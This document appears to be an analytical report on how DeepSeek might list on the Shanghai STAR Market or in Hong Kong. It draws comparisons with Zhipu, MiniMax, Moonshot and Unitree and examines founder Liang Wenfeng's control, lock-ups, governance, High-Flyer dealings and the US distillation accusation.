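Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, began trading on 8 January. It sold its shares at HK$116.20 each and raised HK$4.3 billion, according to 财经网's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026). MiniMax followed a day later at HK$165 a share and raised about HK$4.8 billion.

Heavy losses at Zhipu and MiniMax did not put Hong Kong investors off, even though both companies were losing far more than DeepSeek reportedly is. Zhipu lost 4.7 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 724 million yuan. MiniMax lost $512 million in the first nine months of that year on revenue of $53 million, although much of the loss was a non-cash accounting charge.

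Zhipu's accounts also cast some doubt on DeepSeek's leaked figures. Zhipu's gross margin on selling access to its models was 18.9% in 2025, 财经网 reports, against the 82.9% reported for DeepSeek. DeepSeek may run its models much more cheaply, or it may leave out costs that an auditor would include, such as the use of High-Flyer's processors.

Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 954 million yuan and MiniMax's was about 786 million, according to LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* (2026). DeepSeek reportedly took in 475 million yuan in seven months. DeepSeek moves ahead of MiniMax on annualised revenue, with Zhipu at $1.6 billion in August, DeepSeek at $1 billion in September and MiniMax at over $800 million in August. LatePost points out that neither of the two listed companies, Zhipu and MiniMax, has clearly explained what it counts as annualised revenue. A listing would give investors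 audited accounts for DeepSeek, but the company could still quote less strictly defined figures alongside them.

### What happened to the share prices

By 17 June, Zhipu's shares had reached HK$1,660, fourteen times the offer price. The company was then worth HK$740 billion (about 636 billion yuan), slightly more than DeepSeek's reported value after its second round. The shares later peaked at HK$2,980, according to 金融界.

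Zhipu's shares probably fell at least 70% from their peak. Z.AI Co., Ltd.'s *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), Zhipu's monthly return to the Hong Kong exchange, lists convertible bonds that holders can exchange for shares at HK$892.50. Companies normally set this conversion price above the market price at the time they agree the sale. Zhipu sold the bonds sometime between 22 June and the end of October, so its shares had probably dropped below HK$892.50 by then. At that price the company would be worth about 374 billion yuan. Even at half that price, investors who bought in the IPO would have shares worth nearly four times what they paid.

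Prices were still swinging sharply in December. On the morning of 4 December, MiniMax rose 48% and Zhipu 20%, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026). Three days earlier, they had been up about 4% and 8.5% respectively, 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型概念股走强 智谱涨超8%* (2026) reports. In mid-October, both had fallen more than 10% in a day. A valuation of DeepSeek based on these two companies will therefore vary greatly with the date used.

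Some of the pressure on the shares came from early investors who were free to sell. The first lock-ups at Zhipu AI and MiniMax ended in July, at the start of a wave of expiries that released shares worth $11.5 billion, according to *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end* (Chan, 2026). DeepSeek's private investors would have to hold their shares for years after a Shanghai listing, so similar selling would come much later. Until then few shares would trade, which tends to make the price more volatile.

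Hong Kong also let both companies raise money again quickly. In July, MiniMax set out to raise HK$16 billion from new shares and convertible bonds, more than three times its IPO proceeds (Hsiao, 2026, *MiniMax bets US$2 billion on AI infrastructure*). Its share price was falling at the time. Zhipu's convertible bonds have a face value of 20.14 billion yuan, over five times what it raised in January. They pay no interest but fall due in 2027, so Zhipu will have to repay them in cash if its share price is too low to make conversion worthwhile.

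### Zhipu's unfinished route to Shanghai

Zhipu registered for tutoring with the CSRC's Beijing office in April 2025 to prepare for a mainland listing, but it debuted in Hong Kong almost nine months later. A tutoring registration by DeepSeek would therefore be good evidence that it was preparing for a mainland listing, though the company could still sell shares elsewhere first.

Zhipu began its tutoring with the investment bank CICC and added a second firm, Guotai Haitong, in February 2026. By June, 财经网 named only Guotai Haitong as the tutoring firm. CITIC's reported role at DeepSeek could also change without ending DeepSeek's plan to list.

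After listing in Hong Kong, Zhipu still wanted to list in Shanghai for the higher valuations and mainland investors, according to a February summary by DoNews. On 1 June it announced that it would try to raise 15 billion yuan there, including 12 billion to develop its general-purpose models. DoNews puts the planned sale at between 9.1 million and 38.8 million shares, or 2% to 8% of the company's shares after the sale, which is below even the lower STAR Market minimum of 10%. Zhipu can presumably sell less because its publicly held shares in Hong Kong count towards the minimum. DeepSeek would not have that option because it has no listed shares.

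In early July some Chinese media reported that Zhipu had withdrawn from tutoring. The company said this was seriously at odds with the facts and that the tutoring was complete, according to *智谱回应“A股上市辅导撤回”传闻* (可杨, 2026). But at the end of November, more than 19 months after Zhipu registered, its exchange return still listed only Hong Kong shares and unlisted shares, with none trading in Shanghai.

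Zhipu may have chosen to wait, rather than being delayed by objections from regulators. Its bonds had already raised more than 20 billion yuan, which was more than it was seeking in Shanghai, and its share price had fallen sharply.

### Moonshot's plan

Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi chatbot, is DeepSeek's closest unlisted rival. It had completed its last private round at a valuation of about $50 billion and was aiming for a Hong Kong IPO in the first quarter of 2027, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in 凤凰网科技's *月之暗面完成IPO前融资 估值500亿美元 拟明年第一季度香港上市* (2026). The IPO might raise as much as $5 billion. Bloomberg's sources warned on 6 October that its timing could still change.

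LatePost reports that Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said at the end of 2025 that he was in no hurry to list. Eight months later the company had applied to list. Liang also dropped his reluctance in 2026. Both DeepSeek and Moonshot were running short of computing power at the time, and Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers for a while after it released its K3 model in July.

The reporting on Moonshot helps show how far to trust unnamed sources on dates. On 3 August a Chinese news service reported that the company might apply that month. An insider called this untrue, according to TechNode's *Insider says report of Moonshot AI filing for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). On Wednesday 2 September LatePost reported that Moonshot had filed confidentially "this week", which could mean Monday 31 August. If it filed that Monday, the insider was wrong, and if it filed later, the insider was right by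 a day or two at most. Either way, the original report was a much better guide to what the company was doing. Moonshot declined to comment.

On 29 July, Moonshot registered as a joint-stock company and added a head of finance to its list of officers, 凤凰网科技 reports. It filed for a listing about five weeks later. DeepSeek will have to make the same conversion, which would appear in the company register.

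After regulators introduced new rules, Moonshot also had to take apart its original structure, in which an overseas holding company sat above the Chinese business, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. DeepSeek would not have to do this, because Liang set it up as a mainland company.

In September Moonshot was also reportedly considering a second listing in Shanghai. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) attributes this to Moonshot's need for cash and the queue to list in Hong Kong.

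### Unitree and DeepSeek's shares in it

Unitree, the Hangzhou robot maker, is the best guide to how DeepSeek's listing might proceed. It registered for tutoring in July 2025 with the same CSRC office DeepSeek would use, and CITIC Securities prepared it for the listing. The tutoring ended in November, the exchange accepted the application in March 2026, and the listing committee approved it on 1 June.

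In early August Unitree priced its shares at 150.80 yuan and issued 40.45 million of them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek Takes RMB141 Million Strategic Placement in Unitree IPO* (2026). That comes to 6.1 billion yuan. Trading normally starts within about two weeks of pricing, so the whole process takes about 13 months.

Unitree offered shares equal to about 10% of the enlarged company. Its share capital after the offering was just over 400 million yuan, the threshold above which a company can offer as little as 10%, and this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

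DeepSeek bought its shares in Unitree through a strategic placement. In an ordinary STAR Market offering, institutions bid for most of the shares and individuals apply for the rest. Strategic investors instead commit in advance to buy at the price set by the bidding, and they accept a lock-up of at least a year in return for a guaranteed allocation. DeepSeek received about 933,900 shares, or 2.3% of the offering, for 140.8 million yuan and cannot sell them for 36 months. Unitree said it chose its strategic investors partly for possible cooperation on large models and robots.

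DIGITIMES's *What the DeepSeek-Unitree tie-up reveals about China's hard-tech financing* (2026) points out that the buyer was DeepSeek itself, not Liang or one of his funds. The purchase cost less than 0.3% of what DeepSeek had raised in June, so it made little difference to the company's finances. But it required DeepSeek to put its ownership on record, which a company determined to stay private might have avoided.

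Strategic placements could matter more when DeepSeek sells its own shares. Even the smallest permitted offering might have to raise about 67 billion yuan. The chipmaker SMIC, which raised 53 billion yuan in Shanghai in 2020, placed half of its initial offering with strategic investors, including state funds. DeepSeek could do something similar, and the strategic investors would have to hold their shares for at least a year.

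### How long Shanghai takes

Moore Threads and MetaX, which design AI processors, were both unprofitable when they listed in Shanghai in December 2025. They resemble DeepSeek more than Unitree does in that respect, since Unitree expected a profit of over 258 million yuan for the first half of 2026.

| Company | Venue | First trading day | Months from tutoring to trading | Money raised | Founders' control |
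|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Hong Kong | 8 January 2026 | No tutoring required | HK$4.3 billion | About a third of votes before listing |
| Zhipu | STAR Market | None by end of November 2026 | More than 19, unfinished | 15 billion yuan planned | As above |
| MiniMax | Hong Kong | 9 January 2026 | No tutoring required | HK$4.8 billion | Shares with extra votes |
| Unitree | STAR Market | August 2026, on the usual schedule | About 13 | 6.1 billion yuan | 35% of shares when tutoring began |
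| Moore Threads | STAR Market | 5 December 2025 | About 13 | 8.0 billion yuan | 36% of shares before the sale |
| MetaX | STAR Market | 17 December 2025 | About 11 | 4.2 billion yuan | 23% of shares before the sale |

The three companies that reached the STAR Market spent much of this time getting ready to apply. The exchange accepted Moore Threads' application more than seven months after its tutoring began, MetaX's after more than five and Unitree's after about eight. DeepSeek would have to prepare much faster than any of them did to apply as soon as the three-month minimum ends.

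The next stage, from acceptance to the first trade, was also slow, taking 158 days for Moore Threads and 170 for MetaX. SMIC took only 45 days in 2020. A company the government wants listed could still move that quickly, but SMIC's timeline is a poor basis for a forecast. If the exchange accepted DeepSeek's application in early February 2027 and then moved at Moore Threads' pace, the shares would start trading in mid-July.

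These figures probably make the process look quicker and more reliable than it is, because they come from companies that succeeded. A company that gives up before it registers for tutoring leaves no public trace. Zhipu's unfinished attempt is the only one in the table that can correct for this bias, and outsiders can follow it only because Zhipu is already listed elsewhere.

The comparison is also weak because DeepSeek is much larger. At their offer prices, Unitree was worth about 61 billion yuan and Zhipu about 46 billion. DeepSeek's second funding round valued it at ten times as much as Unitree and thirteen times as much as Zhipu. The exchange might take longer over such a large offering, or wait for a strong market so that the offering doesn't draw money away from other shares. It might equally give DeepSeek priority. Liang also has more control than any founder in the table, none of whom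 began with more than about a third of the shares.

### Shanghai or Hong Kong for a company like DeepSeek

A Hong Kong listing would open DeepSeek's shares to more kinds of investor. Foreign funds and anyone with a brokerage account there can buy without mainland approval. On the STAR Market, an individual needs at least 500,000 yuan in their account and two years' trading experience. Foreign institutions need a licence or must wait until the exchanges add the shares to their cross-border trading link. These restrictions are a real disadvantage for an offering of 67 billion yuan, although the demand for DeepSeek's private rounds suggests that mainland money alone might be enough.

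Companies also raise different currencies in the two markets. A Hong Kong offering brings in Hong Kong dollars, which are easy to spend abroad, so it would help a laboratory rent foreign data centres. DeepSeek's largest known purchase is Huawei processors for a site in Inner Mongolia, and it can pay for those in yuan.

Listing in Hong Kong is faster because it requires no tutoring. Mainland companies still need to complete a CSRC filing first, and the queue that reportedly worried Moonshot could lengthen. China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reports that companies had raised $41.2 billion in Hong Kong by mid-August. The larger difference is in raising money after the IPO. A company listed in Shanghai must normally wait 18 months before it proposes another share sale, or six if it has spent most of the money from the last one, and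 the exchange then reviews the new sale. MiniMax went back to investors after six months. For a company that has to keep replacing its processors, this difference may be the strongest argument for Hong Kong.

Shanghai's record of underpricing new shares is a concern for existing shareholders. Moore Threads sold its shares at 114.28 yuan, and they closed the first day at about 600. At that closing price, the offering would have raised 42 billion yuan instead of 8 billion. Underpricing also happens in Hong Kong, where MiniMax's shares doubled on their first day, although Zhipu's rose only 13%. If DeepSeek's shares rose to five times the offer price, the public would have bought a tenth of the company for a fifth of what it was apparently willing to pay.

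Voting rules matter less in the choice between Hong Kong and Shanghai, because Liang could keep control in either place. Both exchanges limit shares with extra votes to ten votes each. MiniMax has such shares in Hong Kong, as the "W" after its name on the exchange indicates.

DeepSeek probably has political reasons to list in Shanghai. The government opened the STAR Market to unprofitable model developers in June 2026, and a listing there by DeepSeek, the best known of them, would be an obvious success for the policy. A national AI fund is also a direct shareholder in DeepSeek. A Hong Kong listing is still possible, though. Beijing let Zhipu list there a year after the United States put the company on a trade blacklist.

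DeepSeek could list in one market and add a second later. CATL, one of DeepSeek's largest outside investors, listed in Shenzhen in 2018 and in Hong Kong in 2025, when it wanted money to expand abroad.

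## How a listing would change ownership and governance

Liang would almost certainly keep control of DeepSeek after a listing. He would still control about 90% of the votes if new shares made up 10% of the company's enlarged capital, and 75% if they made up 25%. A listing would change his obligations more than his power, because DeepSeek would have to publish accounts, appoint independent directors and put its largest dealings with High-Flyer to a vote in which he could not take part.

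### Who would own what after the sale

A company registry entry of 17 November replaces the October estimates of who owns DeepSeek, which were all accurate to within a percentage point. According to 东方财富网, the entry lists five shareholders, including a new partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, which holds the shares of nearly all the second-round investors. The second round added 17.43% of the registered capital. Dividing the round's 105.5 billion yuan by that share gives a post-money valuation of about 605 billion yuan, 10 billion less than the press reported.

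The table assumes that DeepSeek sells only new shares, that existing holders buy none of them, and that nobody exercises options first. Votes are proportional to capital.

| Holder | Stake in November 2026 | After a 10% issue | After a 25% issue | Who votes the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en | 49.7% | 44.7% | 37.3% | Liang |
| Liang, in his own name | 25.6% | 23.0% | 19.2% | Liang |
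| Second-round investors, through Chengyan | 17.3% | 15.5% | 12.9% | Liang |
| First-round investors, through Chengli | 7.0% | 6.3% | 5.3% | Liang |
| National AI industry fund | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% | The fund |
| Public | – | 10.0% | 25.0% | The public |
| Votes Liang controls | 99.6% | 89.6% | 74.7% | |

The smaller issue would reduce every existing stake by a tenth, and the larger one by a quarter. Liang's share of DeepSeek's value, which 东方财富网 puts at about 67.42%, would fall to 60.7% or 50.6%. The 67.42% figure implies that he owns 84% of Cheng'en, the same as in 2024, although whoever calculated it may have used the 2024 number.

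Staff options could further dilute existing shareholders, unless Cheng'en supplied the shares. If DeepSeek issued new shares for the whole of its reported 5% option pool before the IPO, every other stake would shrink by about 5%.

### Two ways to keep control

Liang controls the outside investors' shares by managing the partnerships that hold them, Chengli and Chengyan. 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) reports that he does this through Hangzhou Chengce, a firm he owns 99% of. When 31 investors joined Chengyan, Chengce's portion of its capital fell from 83.33% to 0.0001%, and Liang was no longer listed as a direct partner. He can therefore vote shares that other people bought for more than 100 billion yuan, though he has almost no money of his own in Chengyan.

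Weighted voting rights would give him a second way to keep control. If each share in his own name carried ten votes, the STAR Market's maximum, and every other share carried one, he could hold a majority without a partnership. After a 10% issue, he would own 23 of every 100 shares, which would carry 230 of the 307 votes, or about 75%.

| Arrangement | Before the IPO | After a 10% issue | After a 25% issue |
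|---|---|---|---|
| Liang votes all three partnerships' shares | 99.6% | 89.6% | 74.7% |
| Investors in Chengli and Chengyan vote for themselves | 75.3% | 67.8% | 56.5% |
| Ten votes a share for Liang's own holding, and no partnership votes with him | 77.5% | 75.0% | 70.4% |

Only the partnership method seems to be in place. It can probably pass a listing review, since partnerships often own shares in companies that list in Shanghai, but the exchange will want to know who is behind the partnerships and what those people have agreed. Reviewers may also ask whether Chengyan is really a private fund and so has to register as one.

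In September 金融界 reported that DeepSeek was adjusting its ownership structure to meet STAR Market requirements. Two months later the new investors still joined a partnership that Liang manages, so his advisers presumably expect this structure to meet the requirements. 东方财富网 reports that one state-owned investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from such a structure, and that others who asked for better terms were told the terms were not negotiable.

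Chengce's control of the partnerships' votes could end in several ways. The partners might be able to replace Chengce as manager, depending on agreements that are not public. Once the lock-ups end, the partnerships could sell their shares or hand them to the investors, and the new owners would then vote the shares themselves. The exchange could also ask for changes to the arrangement before the listing.

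If Liang lost control of the investors' partnerships, he would still have 67.8% of the votes after a 10% issue, through Cheng'en and his own shares. That is just above the two-thirds needed for the most important decisions. Any issue above about 11.5% would take him below two-thirds of all votes, and so would a 10% issue if the company had first issued shares for the whole option pool. In practice he would need less than two-thirds of all votes, because the law counts only the votes of shareholders who take part in the meeting, and many small investors do not. If he also lost control of Cheng'en, he would have only his own 23%.

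Weighted voting rights should pass review too, because the STAR Market's rules allow them and Liang appears to qualify. His special shares would lose their extra votes and become ordinary shares if he left the board, died or sold them. Each special share would also carry only one vote on mergers and changes to the articles of association.

Liang might want special shares to keep control if DeepSeek issues more shares later, though he doesn't need them for the IPO itself. After a 10% IPO, three more issues of the same relative size would reduce the combined votes of Cheng'en's shares and his own to about 49%. If his own shares had ten votes each, they alone would still have 67% of the votes. DeepSeek might well make three more issues because it has to keep buying processors, and it can't create special shares after it lists.

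### When the investors could leave

The reported five-year lock-up is a contract, so the parties could presumably agree to shorten it, but the lock-ups in the listing rules apply whether or not the parties consent. The table compares the two kinds of lock-up, assuming that DeepSeek applies in April 2027, lists in September 2027 and makes no profit until after 2032.

| Holder | Reported contract | Listing rules |
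|---|---|---|
| Liang and Cheng'en | None reported | End of 2030, then limited sales for two years |
| First-round investors in Chengli | June 2031 | Probably the same as Liang |
| Second-round investors in Chengyan | Possibly three years, to late 2029 | Probably the same as Liang |
| National AI fund | None reported | July 2029 for its first shares, November 2029 for the rest |
| Buyers in the IPO | – | None for most; at least a year for strategic investors |

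The three-year figure for the second round comes from 金融界, which described it in September as an expectation. It may make no difference, because Liang controls Chengyan and the exchange would probably apply the same lock-up to Chengyan's shares as to his own. Second-round investors would then have to wait a year longer than their contract requires.

Even after that, in 2031 and 2032, the rules would let a controlling shareholder of a company that is still unprofitable sell only 2% of the company a year. If the exchange applied one limit to Liang and all his partnerships together, they could sell a combined 4% of the company over the two years. The outside investors in Chengli and Chengyan would own about 22% between them. Even if Liang and Cheng'en sold nothing, those investors could sell less than a fifth of their shares under that limit by the end of 2032.

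The special restrictions on an unprofitable company end once it makes a profit, although the basic 36-month restriction would still apply. Liang and his investors therefore have a reason to want a profit by about 2029, regardless of their views on research.

### The state fund's vote

The national AI fund is the only outside investor with shares in its own name. It bought more in the second round, for about 0.98 billion yuan at the round's price, and now holds 0.3925% of DeepSeek.

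Its shares carry votes, but after a 10% issue it would have only 0.35% of the total, below the 1% that Chinese company law requires to put a proposal to a shareholders' meeting. It would also lose the right to ask to inspect the account books when DeepSeek becomes a joint-stock company. Any shareholder in a limited company has that right, but in a joint-stock company it is restricted to those who have held at least 3% for 180 days.

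The fund may have other rights by contract. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026), an essay by a commentator writing as 舒书, says the fund can vote only on questions about computing power. The wording also leaves open whether the fund may name a director. But the essay also says Liang has 100% of the votes, which is hard to reconcile with the fund having one, and warns that nobody has officially confirmed the terms. A right to name a director would not be unusual. In 2021 a state-backed investor gained a board seat at a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing when it took a 1% stake. DeepSeek would have to disclose any such right in its prospectus, and the exchange might ask the company to cancel it.

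Much more state money has come in without voting rights. State-owned investors supplied 27% of the second round, according to 东方财富网, which would give them about 4.7% of DeepSeek. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* describes some of them as among the country's most powerful state-backed institutions. Apart from the national fund, they are limited partners in a firm that Liang controls. The government influences DeepSeek mainly through its power to approve models, listings and processor imports, which it would have even if it owned no shares.

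### A board with outsiders on it

DeepSeek has already hired some of the management a listed company needs. 东方财富网 reports that Yan Wentao became chief financial officer in late September; Reuters had earlier reported only a planned appointment. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek增资至约1992万* (2026) lists Pei Tian, not Liang, as the legal representative, the person who can sign for the company.

After a listing, at least a third of DeepSeek's board would have to be independent directors, who could not work for the company or High-Flyer. One of them would have to be an accounting specialist. Independent directors would also form the majority of the audit committee, which has to approve the financial reports, the choice of auditor and the appointment of a finance chief before the full board votes on them.

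Liang would still choose most of the directors. Listed companies with a shareholder as large as Liang must use cumulative voting, which lets shareholders put all their votes behind one candidate. A group is sure of one seat if it has more than 1/(n + 1) of the votes, where n is the number of seats. If DeepSeek had six ordinary board seats, the threshold would be one-seventh, or 14.3%. Public shareholders with 10% would fall short, but with 25% they could elect one director if enough of them voted for the same person.

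Other rights also depend on the size of a shareholding. A shareholder needs 1% to make a proposal and 10% to force an extra meeting. At the second-round price, 1% of DeepSeek after a 10% issue would cost about 6.7 billion yuan, so only large institutions could afford it alone. Small shareholders would have better protection in court, where they can sue over false statements in a prospectus and a state-backed investor protection body can bring a case for all of them.

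DeepSeek would have to publish audited annual results within four months of the end of each period, half-year results within two months and quarterly results within one. It would also have to announce important events as they happened, including the loss of core technical staff. Liang stopped a fundraising in July partly because his remarks leaked. As head of a listed company, he could no longer give large investors important information that he kept from everyone else.

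### Dealings with High-Flyer

Public shareholders would have the most power over deals between DeepSeek and Liang's hedge fund. Under the STAR Market's 2019 rules, a deal with a related company needs a shareholders' vote if it exceeds 30 million yuan and 1% of the listed company's assets or market value. Shareholders with an interest in the deal must abstain. That would exclude Liang, Cheng'en, Chengli and Chengyan, leaving only the public and the national fund. After a 10% issue, the public would hold about 97% of the eligible votes.

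Few deals would be large enough to require a vote from which Liang has to abstain. If DeepSeek's assets consisted mostly of the money it had raised, the 1% threshold would be about 2 billion yuan, and renting a processor cluster that High-Flyer started building in 2021 would probably cost much less. Smaller deals would go to the board, and a majority of the independent directors would first have to approve any that exceeded 0.1% of assets or market value. Liang's votes can elect those directors, so their approval is a weaker check than a vote without him.

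Auditors would have to review DeepSeek's past dealings with High-Flyer before the listing, including any loans and any staff who worked for both companies. A loan on ordinary terms would be easy to explain, but if High-Flyer undercharged DeepSeek for the use of its processors, DeepSeek might have to re-estimate its past costs in its accounts.

### What a prospectus would reveal

| Subject | What DeepSeek would probably have to disclose |
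|---|---|
| Ownership | Final owners behind each partnership, and any special rights |
| Accounts | Audited revenue, costs and losses for three years |
| High-Flyer | Loans, shared staff, processors and prices paid |
| Staff | Core technical personnel, recent departures and option terms |
| Chip supply | Main suppliers, dependence on them and the effect of export controls |
| Investments | Its purchases of shares in other companies |
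| Training data | Its origin and any disputes over it |
| Use of the money | Projects, costs and timetable |

DeepSeek made small investments of about 175 million yuan in the offering of CXMT, a memory chip maker, and 141 million in Unitree's, according to 智通财经's *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO 计划今年启动IPO进程* (2026). The article describes DeepSeek as having invested through its funds, whereas DIGITIMES reports that the company itself bought the Unitree shares. A prospectus would show which account is correct.

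Some investors are also possible suppliers or customers. 东方财富网 reports that one of the funds behind Chengyan has 13 listed companies as investors, including the processor designer MetaX. Several internet platforms that invested also plan to do business with DeepSeek. If any became a major customer, readers of the accounts would want to know whether it paid a normal price.

Chip supply would be the hardest subject to cover in the prospectus. DeepSeek reportedly uses Nvidia processors, which the United States restricts, and is waiting for large deliveries from Huawei. Naming its suppliers could expose them to American sanctions. The exchange can let a company leave out commercial or state secrets, so the prospectus might give the share of purchases from "Supplier A" without identifying the company. DeepSeek would still have to explain what would happen if deliveries stopped.

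CITIC's investment subsidiary holds 7.6522% of Chengyan, according to 东方财富网. That works out to about 1.3% of DeepSeek and a payment of roughly 8 billion yuan. A sponsor with a stake in the company, as CITIC has, must review and disclose the conflict. If disclosure is not enough, an unrelated firm must join as lead sponsor.

The timing of CITIC's investment could cause more trouble. Industry rules from 2016 barred a securities firm's investment subsidiary from buying into a company once the firm had started work on that company's listing. CITIC was doing due diligence by 9 September, and Chengyan's new capital arrived at the end of October. If the rule still applies, the outcome may depend on when CITIC agreed to invest and when it began work on the listing, and neither date is public. DeepSeek could solve the problem by using another sponsor, but this would cause some delay.

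### The accusation of distillation

The day before Reuters reported CITIC's role, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The Next Web reported that DeepSeek was among the six in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer might send millions of questions to a rival's model and train its own to imitate the answers, which costs far less than discovering what works through experiments.

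Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use it to build competing products. In July talks with the United States, Chinese officials defended it as a standard method, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026). A US official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and none of these statements establishes what DeepSeek did.

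DeepSeek's researchers told the reviewers of their R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that web pages used in training could have contained text written by other AI systems. Their answer doesn't cover the models DeepSeek has released since.

A listing would make it riskier for DeepSeek to deny distillation, because the company would have to account for its training data. If the prospectus denied distillation and evidence of it appeared later, investors could sue for their losses. It would be safer to describe the accusation as a risk and explain how the company controls its data.

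The accusation is unlikely to stop a Shanghai listing by itself, since Beijing let Zhipu go public after the United States blacklisted it. The commercial risk is greater. Washington could put DeepSeek under new sanctions, American companies could cut off suspicious accounts or sue, and foreign customers could avoid its models. If distillation was important to DeepSeek's progress, losing access to American models would also slow that progress, and investors would be paying for research partly done by others.

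### Research or profit

Liang told investors at a meeting in May that DeepSeek was interested in "anything relevant to enhance the intelligence" of its models and in nothing else, according to a source quoted by Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. The same source said that by leading the first round, Liang would ensure that he kept steering the company. On this view, his control protects the research because shareholders who want a quick profit can't outvote him.

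The opposite view is that shareholders can put pressure on a company without winning votes. Liu Xiaojie, the journalist who wrote the November article in 东方财富网, argues that the new money has already complicated DeepSeek's relations with investors and raised commercial expectations. 舒书 sees a conflict in the business itself, because free models draw away customers who might have paid. In 舒书's worst case, rivals catch up, losses continue and Liang controls the company in name only. 舒书 thinks the most likely outcome is a limited move towards commercial products, with Liang still in charge.

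Public shareholders with 10% or even 25% of DeepSeek wouldn't have enough votes to make it charge for its models, close a research project or replace Liang. They might sue if he enriched himself at the company's expense, but a court probably wouldn't interfere with a decision to publish a model's weights, because that is an ordinary business judgement.

The need for money would put more pressure on Liang. After a 10% IPO at the second-round price, DeepSeek would be worth about 673 billion yuan and could raise another 50 billion by selling 6.9% of its shares. If the share price halved, it would have to sell 12.9% to raise the same amount. A low price would also make staff options worth less, and the only motive for the IPO that sources have attributed to Liang is keeping researchers. He could ignore disappointed shareholders for a year or two, unless he needed them to pay for the next data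 centre.

DeepSeek has faced pressure to make money even without public shareholders. It raised its prices twice in the summer of 2026, when Liang controlled more than 99% of the votes. The listing process adds to this pressure because the exchange requires a model developer to present a definite plan for making money. Liang's control lets him decide how to respond, but it doesn't guarantee that he will choose research, and he has already changed his mind about outside investors.

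Open releases seem more at risk than research after a listing. DeepSeek would present its research to investors as its advantage, while each free release visibly loses it customers. The company could compromise by selling access to its best model for six months before publishing the weights, which would be easy to adopt and hard for outsiders to object to. Liang told investors in May that he expected to keep releasing even the strongest models, but he didn't commit to a schedule.

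The listing rules would not require DeepSeek to become profitable quickly. A STAR Market company risks delisting if it loses money and its yearly revenue is below 100 million yuan. DeepSeek reportedly took in more than four times that amount in the first seven months of 2026.
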